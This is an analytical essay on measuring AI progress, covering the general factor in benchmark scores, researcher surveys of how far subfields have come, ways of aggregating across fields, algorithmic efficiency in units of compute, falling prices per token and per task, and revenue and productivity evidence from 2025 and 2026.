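If all benchmark scores depended on a single ability, a gain on one benchmark would be good evidence of gains on the others. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that equals 1 when the rankings are identical. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

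Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), this sum accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70%, with signs of two more factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to the choice of models and tests.

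A strong common factor is compatible with very unequal rates of progress. Here are invented scores for three models in two fields:

| Release | Programming | Contract law |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | 20% |
| 2025 | 40% | 22% |
| 2026 | 60% | 24% |

Progress in programming can correlate perfectly with progress in another field, with one factor explaining all the variation, even when programming is improving ten times as fast. Analysts usually rescale every benchmark to the same average and spread before they look for factors, which removes the difference in speed. For a similar reason, Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and software can show a sudden jump in one field but not a long-run difference in rates, as *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

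The invented example also shows how time alone can produce a correlation. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will seem related if the models span several years. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) measured this effect across 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, which is still large. The drop is uncertain, since its 95% interval includes zero. So even among models released at the same time, those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is better evidence of a real link than the raw correlations.

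Zhu also tried to predict scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors raised this to 81%. So an average can predict scores on a benchmark it doesn't include, at least when it includes similar ones. Zhu didn't try the harder test of leaving out all four at once.

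### What the factor can't show about untested fields

Statisticians usually assume that test-takers are separate individuals, but AI models aren't. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train different models on overlapping text, and know which benchmarks others will use to judge them. These practices would create a common factor in the models' scores even if the skills being tested were largely unrelated.

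The factor may also be weakening. In Krakauer's data, it explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% after reasoning models arrived. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so confirming the decline would require more data.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but skills that nobody has tested or trained would still improve in a deep world and might not in a contingent one.

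Progress in one field of AI sometimes carries over to others, but not always. AlphaGo's mastery of Go gave it no other skills, whereas language models trained to predict ordinary text learned to do many jobs that had previously required specialised systems.

Epoch's second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. It separates models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five models at the agentic end were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the benefits apparently didn't extend fully to mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, but Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found a similar pattern in later models. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the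 mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. If it is, outsiders can't tell whether skills spread from coding to mathematics or Anthropic worked on mathematics directly.

A better test would use a new benchmark for an unusual skill and check whether scores on it follow the general factor. Epoch proposes this but sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what developers included in the training data, so they can't be sure that a skill is unusual for a model. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, so published benchmarks aren't a fair sample. Even a clear result would apply only to language models. Cars and robots often run on other systems, with sensors and moving parts, and correlations among language benchmarks can't show how fast those systems are improving.

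### Asking researchers about their own fields

Starting from fields instead of benchmarks avoids some of this selection. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, did this in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012). He asked what fraction of the distance from its level 20 years earlier to human-level ability AI had covered. He put his own area, the use of probability in AI, at 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with 20 years' experience roughly agreed.

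If a field covers 5% of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same rate, the whole journey takes 400 years. At 10% it takes 200. Hanson went on to ask researchers in other subfields, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists their answers. Some of them imply the following:

| Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |
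| Natural language processing (2013 answer) | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

The estimates below human level differ by a factor of more than 40, so the forecast depends heavily on which subfield one takes to represent AI. Each is also one researcher's opinion. In 2016 another researcher put progress on language at 10%, half the figure in the table, though he had seen progress accelerate over the previous five years.

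AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compared Hanson's answers with those from its own 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. That survey asked people how far their subfield had come since they entered it. AI Impacts extended each answer in a straight line and took the median number of years from 2020 to human level:

| Who answered | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's contacts, about 15 people | 372 |
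| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield (8 people) | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years (38 people) | 86 |
| 2016 survey, everyone (107 people) | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years (69 people) | 24 |
| 2016 survey, answers about narrow subfields | 44 |
| 2016 survey, answers about machine learning or deep learning as a whole | 32 |

The 372 years match an answer of 5% in 2012. If 20 years had covered 5% of the distance by then, the whole distance would take 400 years at the same rate. By 2020, 28 of those years had passed, leaving 372.

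Experience makes such a large difference partly because the question asks researchers about the period they have worked in the field. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in 15 years and another 15% in the next five. A researcher who was there throughout reports 20% in 20 years, and at that rate the rest would take another 80 years. A researcher who arrived five years ago saw the field cover 15 of the remaining 95 percentage points, or about 16%, and at that rate the rest would take about 27 years. Both reports are accurate, but they give different forecasts because progress sped up. This probably explains part of the gap, since 67% of respondents to the 2016 survey said that progress in their subfield was accelerating. AI Impacts also suggests that newer researchers may overrate recent advances.

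The choice of subject matters less, but machine learning as a whole seemed 12 years closer to human level than the narrow subfields did, even though one would expect the whole to reach human level no earlier than its parts.

### How the estimates look now

The estimates for language turned out to be too slow. An answer of 20% in 2013 implies human-level performance in 2093, but within about ten years, language models could translate, summarise and answer questions about as well as people on many standard tests. The other answers are harder to check, because nobody defined human-level knowledge representation or said what would count as 10% of the way there.

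The arithmetic assumes that every percentage point takes equally long, which was doubtful from the start. A field that covered 5% of the distance in 20 years would need another 380 years at that rate. But if the quantity researchers have in mind doubles every five years, the field needs only 4.3 more doublings, or about 22 years. The same answer is consistent with both forecasts, and the survey didn't establish which one fits what people mean by "distance".

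The straight line also assumes that whatever drove progress will keep growing as before. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the 20 years before Hanson asked. If each further 5% needed another thousandfold increase, reaching human level would require more computing power than anyone could ever build. Either the field would stall long before then, or later progress needs much less extra computing power than the extrapolation implies. When AI Impacts asked researchers directly in 2016 for the date with a 50% chance of human-level AI, their median answer was 40 years away. That is 36 years from 2020, the same as the extrapolation from all respondents, though other ways of asking about the date gave less consistent answers.

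The survey method still has advantages, because it covers subfields that have no benchmark and asks the same question about each. Hanson also insisted on fields as people had defined them 20 years earlier, because anyone looking back can find some area where progress was great and call it a field. Few benchmark studies take this precaution. Researchers could repeat the survey today and ask respondents to list the tasks that would count as human level, so that others could check the answers later. The existing answers are a poor source of dates, but they are useful evidence that subfields differed enormously in how far they seemed to have advanced.

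### An average field or the slowest field

AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Other options are to use the average across subfields or to require that every subfield reach human level, and this choice can affect the result more than any measurement error.

Suppose time horizons double every 3 months in one field, every 6 months in another and every 20 months in a third, a spread like the one METR found. In two years they grow 256-fold, 16-fold and 2.3-fold. Here are three ways to summarise this:

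| Summary | Growth in two years | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 91 times | How much has the total grown, if the fields started equal and a gain in one is as good as a gain in another? |
| Geometric mean | 21 times | How many doublings did the fields have on average? |
| Slowest field | 2.3 times | How much has AI improved at work that needs all three equally? |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the fastest field, which supplies 256 of the 274 units in the total. It suits a buyer who can move all spending to whatever AI does best. The geometric mean counts doublings in every field equally and corresponds to one doubling every 5.5 months. It is the most natural answer to "how fast is AI improving?", provided a doubling means something similar in each field.

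Full automation depends on the slowest field, because a job needs a person until AI can do every essential part of it. Suppose a job requires a horizon 64 times today's in all three fields, which is six doublings. The arithmetic mean of the three horizons reaches that level after 22 months and the geometric mean after 33. The individual fields reach it after 18, 36 and 120 months, so it takes ten years before AI can do the whole job.

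Many jobs are less rigid than this, since a firm can rearrange work to use more of what AI does well. Economists describe this flexibility by an elasticity of substitution, σ. When three fields with growth factors *x*, *y* and *z* count equally, the combined growth is

[(*x*^*r* + *y*^*r* + *z*^*r*)/3]^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/σ

This approaches the arithmetic mean as σ grows without limit, the geometric mean as σ approaches 1, and the slowest field as σ approaches 0. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. For the three fields in the example, 0.61 gives combined growth of about 8 times in two years, and the range gives 2.3 to 15 times. This calculation treats a longer horizon as a proportional gain in output, which is a large simplification. Even so, every elasticity in the range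 gives growth below the geometric mean, so an average of doublings would overstate progress on work that combines the three fields.

Which field delays a job's automation the longest depends on how far behind AI starts in each field, as well as on the doubling time. A field that needs two more doublings at 20 months each will be ready in 40 months, while one that needs 20 doublings at 3 months each will take 60 months, even though AI improves faster there. METR concludes that the date of automation, for AI research or for the wider economy, is likely to depend on progress in the last skills to be automated. Forecasting that date would require both the gap and the growth rate for those skills, but METR's comparison had very few benchmarks where AI was that far behind.

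## Compute, prices and economic output as common units

Computing operations and dollars have two advantages over test scores as units of AI progress. They have a true zero, and they exist in every field. A chess program and a translation program each need some number of operations to do a job, and each job costs money. If better methods halve the computation needed for a chess move of a given quality and for a translation of a given quality, the two fields have gained equally when measured in operations, even though nobody can convert Elo points into translation scores.

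Researchers can measure progress in units of compute by fixing a result and working out how much less computation it takes than before. Suppose a new algorithm solves a problem in one hour that took its predecessor eight hours on the same machine. That gain is equivalent to three doublings of computing power. If computers double in speed every 18 months, people using the old algorithm would have to wait four and a half years for the same improvement.

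### Six unlike fields

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, made an early attempt to compare unlike fields by separating better algorithms from better hardware. She found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50–100% as large as those from hardware, counted in doublings. In the time hardware became 100 times as fast, better algorithms therefore contributed another factor of roughly 10 to 100.

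| Field | Progress | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 5–15% a year in competitions | None, since the competitions used fixed hardware |
| Games | Chess about 50 Elo points a year, Go about one handicap stone a year | About half, with very noisy estimates for chess |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear (computing power grew 10,000-fold) |
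| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Operations research | Some optimisation programs doubled in speed every year | None, since all versions ran on modern hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | – |

Rates of improvement varied widely around the headline figure. In the two fields where hardware stayed fixed, programs in one improved by 5–15% a year and programs in the other by about 100%. Selection explains some of the difference, because people had drawn attention to the optimisation programs and the physics simulations for having improved so much. Satisfiability solvers also appear to improve faster in surveys that chose their problems afterwards than in competitions, so Grace trusts competitions more. For machine learning, the field closest to today's AI, she mostly had accuracy figures, and converting those into computation requires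 knowing how accuracy depends on it.

Grace also suggests choosing a measure that suits the question, since progress can look fast or slow depending on the measure. Her reason for counting in computation is that someone who wants to know whether AI could speed up its own improvement should probably measure research output in the same unit as its inputs, which include computing power.

### Algorithmic progress in language models

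Ho and colleagues estimated the same kind of saving for language models, using the capability scores that they had fitted to benchmark results. They assume that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the number of operations used to train it, *k* is the amount of capability that extra computation buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b*, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less computation.

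The estimate takes three steps:

1. Find *k* from families of models that share a training recipe and differ in the computation used. Within a family *b* stays constant, so the slope of *C* against ln *F* is *k*. Three families from Meta, with four models each, gave an average of 0.168.
2. Use this *k* to calculate *b* for the other models. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. This step leaves out distilled models, which learn from other models' outputs, because their own training computation understates what went into them.
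3. Convert the rise into computation. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, reaching a given capability took about six times less training computation each year.

The uncertainty runs from 1 to 50 times a year, and most of it comes from *k*:

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Yearly fall in computation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2–10) |
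| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7–50) |

A low *k* raises the estimate of algorithmic progress in two ways. Growing computation explains less of the observed progress, which leaves more for algorithms to explain. Each unit of capability is also worth more computation, and this second effect works through an exponential. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

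The method also assumes that *k* never changes. But a new training method might save a factor of two in small runs and a factor of ten in large ones, and then there would be no single rate of algorithmic progress.

On the central estimate, better algorithms account for a little over half of the frontier's advance of 0.55 units a year, although the two figures come from slightly different sets of models. This fits Grace's finding that algorithms and hardware contribute similar amounts, but the range is so wide that it would be consistent with almost any result.

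### Ten times cheaper and ten times better

A developer who needs only a tenth of the computation for the same result can use the rest for a larger training run. With the average *k*, this adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units of capability. That is a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about eight months of progress at the frontier. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of about 242 Elo points. Neither gain would usually be described as a tenfold improvement in capability.

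On these scales, multiplying computation by a given factor adds a fixed amount to capability. Computation therefore measures, on a ratio scale, the resources used to get a result. Converting computation into capability requires *k*, which depends on a capability scale whose intervals are in doubt.

Compute also can't measure a gain if older methods couldn't have produced the result with any realistic amount of compute, because there is no earlier amount to compare with. Some of the most important advances may be of this kind.

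Even computing operations differ in value. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's chips could do 4.6 times as much work for AI agents as a year earlier, while their raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which a count of operations leaves out.

### Price per token and price per task

Prices combine the effects of algorithms and hardware, and they are public. AI companies charge software developers by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Customers care more about the price of a finished task, which can rise even as the price per token falls. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens on a question, while a new one costs $2 per million and uses 20,000 because it reasons at length. The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the price per question has doubled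 from 2 cents to 4 cents.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) summarizes an Epoch AI study of the price per token at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark score.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They give three reasons for the lower figure. They priced whole benchmark runs, which accounts for the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Their data start in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

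In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that the estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Their example is a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025 this cost about $0.30 a question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series. By mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives the fall as roughly 725-fold in under 18 months. That is more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the 13-fold estimate across the five benchmarks.

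The average also doesn't show that the price decline slowed. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper report on the same research, says the fall shrank from 66% a quarter to 32% after two years. Over a year, these rates compound to factors of about 75 and 5. The later factor is close to the lower end of the range Gundlach and colleagues found. Claims about a five-year fall need more caution, because the data begin in 2023 and Epoch extrapolated the earlier values, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

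Zhu instead measured the list price per token across the whole market. He estimated from 21,024 prices how the price changed at constant capability, using a capability scale based on 64 benchmarks.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A token from a model with a given score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark, for the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
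| Roodman and Bye | A question, by the cheapest route to a given score | Since 2023 | 13 times |
| Zhu | A token at constant capability, all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times (1.1 to 2.4) |

Including expensive models explains only part of the gap between Zhu's figure and the others. Even the lowest price per token among models of above-median capability fell by a factor of just 1.6 a year in his data. Changes in the number of tokens per question could explain much of the rest, but Zhu couldn't test this because his token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and his prices per task covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's study. His results for the price per task are consistent with either a rise or a fall.

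### What the price of a fixed score leaves out

Measuring progress at a fixed score does not require a capability scale with equal intervals, since one only has to recognise when two models score the same. The drawback is that the rate depends on which score is chosen. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 per year for the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond and by a factor of 1.7 for the lowest.

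An index for the whole market has to combine these rates, which makes the distances between models matter again. Zhu's scale relied on ten benchmarks to link old models to new ones, and six of them showed signs that models might have trained on the questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it reduced the estimated price decline from 53% a year to 30% under one common correction for measurement error. Under the correction Zhu had chosen in advance, the change was smaller and could have been zero. At least some of the uncertainty about the distances between models therefore carries over to the price estimates.

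Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because larger models and longer reasoning outweighed cheaper tokens. Adjusting for this cost can lower the measured rate of progress. Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year in log-odds, but only by 0.68 after the adjustment. On Mock AIME, the adjustment lowered the rate only from 2.6 to 2.2. Among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, it made no difference, which weakens the evidence that higher spending accounts for about half of the progress on that test.

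Cost per task may be rising only because the tasks are getting harder. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks at their 50% time horizon, and that this ratio hasn't risen as the tasks have grown longer. The ratio is more useful than the price of a token to a firm deciding whether to automate some work.

Prices also respond to competition. To estimate how much of the decline came from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues used models that anyone can download and host, because companies can't charge much more than cost to run them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute a factor of about 3 a year to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives this estimate half the weight when it pools four measures of efficiency.

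Competition can lower prices much faster than that. According to Fortune (2026), the effective price that businesses paid OpenAI fell by 38% between 1 August and early September 2026, and Anthropic's fell by 22%. Customers may also have switched to cheaper models, so these declines should not be taken as a burst of technical progress.

### Revenue and productivity in 2025 and 2026

Capability, revenue and productivity changed at very different rates in these two years. METR's time horizon rose from one hour in February 2025 to about five hours in November. OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. Studies of programmers, who should have benefited most, found much smaller changes in productivity.

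In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to make them 24% faster and believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

METR began a larger trial later that year. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both results were also consistent with AI having no effect. The trial may have understated the benefit, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. As AI tools improve, it gets harder to run experiments that require people to work without them.

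Speeding up individual tasks doesn't necessarily increase final output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. All three could serve as measures of output, but the effect is smaller for those closer to what users receive. Testing and deciding what to build may hold up releases. Users also have limited time for new software, which limits downloads.

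| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon, February to November 2025 | About 5 times longer |

| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2024 to 2025 | More than 3 times higher |
| Time per task with AI, METR's experienced developers | 19% longer, then about 18% shorter |
| Coding activity | Up to 180% higher |
| Software releases | 30% higher |

### Is money the least bad measure?

The best argument for economic measures is that they track what most people want to know. Employment figures, for example, are more useful than a benchmark index to someone worried about jobs. Markets also weight different skills by what people pay for them, whereas an index designer must choose which benchmarks to include and how much each counts.

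These are good reasons to use money to measure AI's effects, but it has serious faults as a measure of how fast capability is improving. Firms need time to buy a system, reorganise work around it and learn where it fails, so revenue this year may reflect models from last year. Adoption can also surge without any new capability if somebody builds a more convenient product around an existing model. Investment depends on what people expect, so it can rise before capability does. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and much of that pays for models that don't exist yet.

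Revenue can fall even when AI becomes more useful. Suppose a company has the only AI that can do a job worth $100 to its customers, and charges $60. If rivals catch up, the price drops to $5, and customers order three times as many jobs, total revenue falls by 75%, although more companies can now do the work and customers are much better off. Conversely, if nearly everyone buys the best model, a slight improvement may bring one company most of the market.

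Economists also face an exchange-rate problem when they add fields together. Imagine a town that spends $100 on translation and $100 on nursing. AI cuts the price of translation to a tenth, and the town buys twice as much of it and the same amount of nursing. At the old prices, output has grown from $200 to $300, or 50%. At the new prices, it has grown from $110 to $120, or 9%. A common compromise, the geometric mean, gives 28%. At new prices, the field where AI helped most counts for least, because AI made its product cheap. (A win at Go or Dota 2 has no market price at all, so money can't compare those.)

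Uncertainty about AI prices makes these problems worse. To measure the growth in a company's real output, statisticians divide its revenue growth by the change in its prices. If revenue triples in a year, real output grows 39-fold by Epoch's estimate of the price decline and fivefold by Zhu's.

A third method follows the price of each existing model and ignores the gain when a better model arrives at a similar price. Zhu calculates that prices measured this way fell by only 7% a year, which would mean real output grew 3.2-fold. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software this way in its consumer price index. Official figures for real output could therefore miss most of the improvement in AI even if statisticians recorded every sale.
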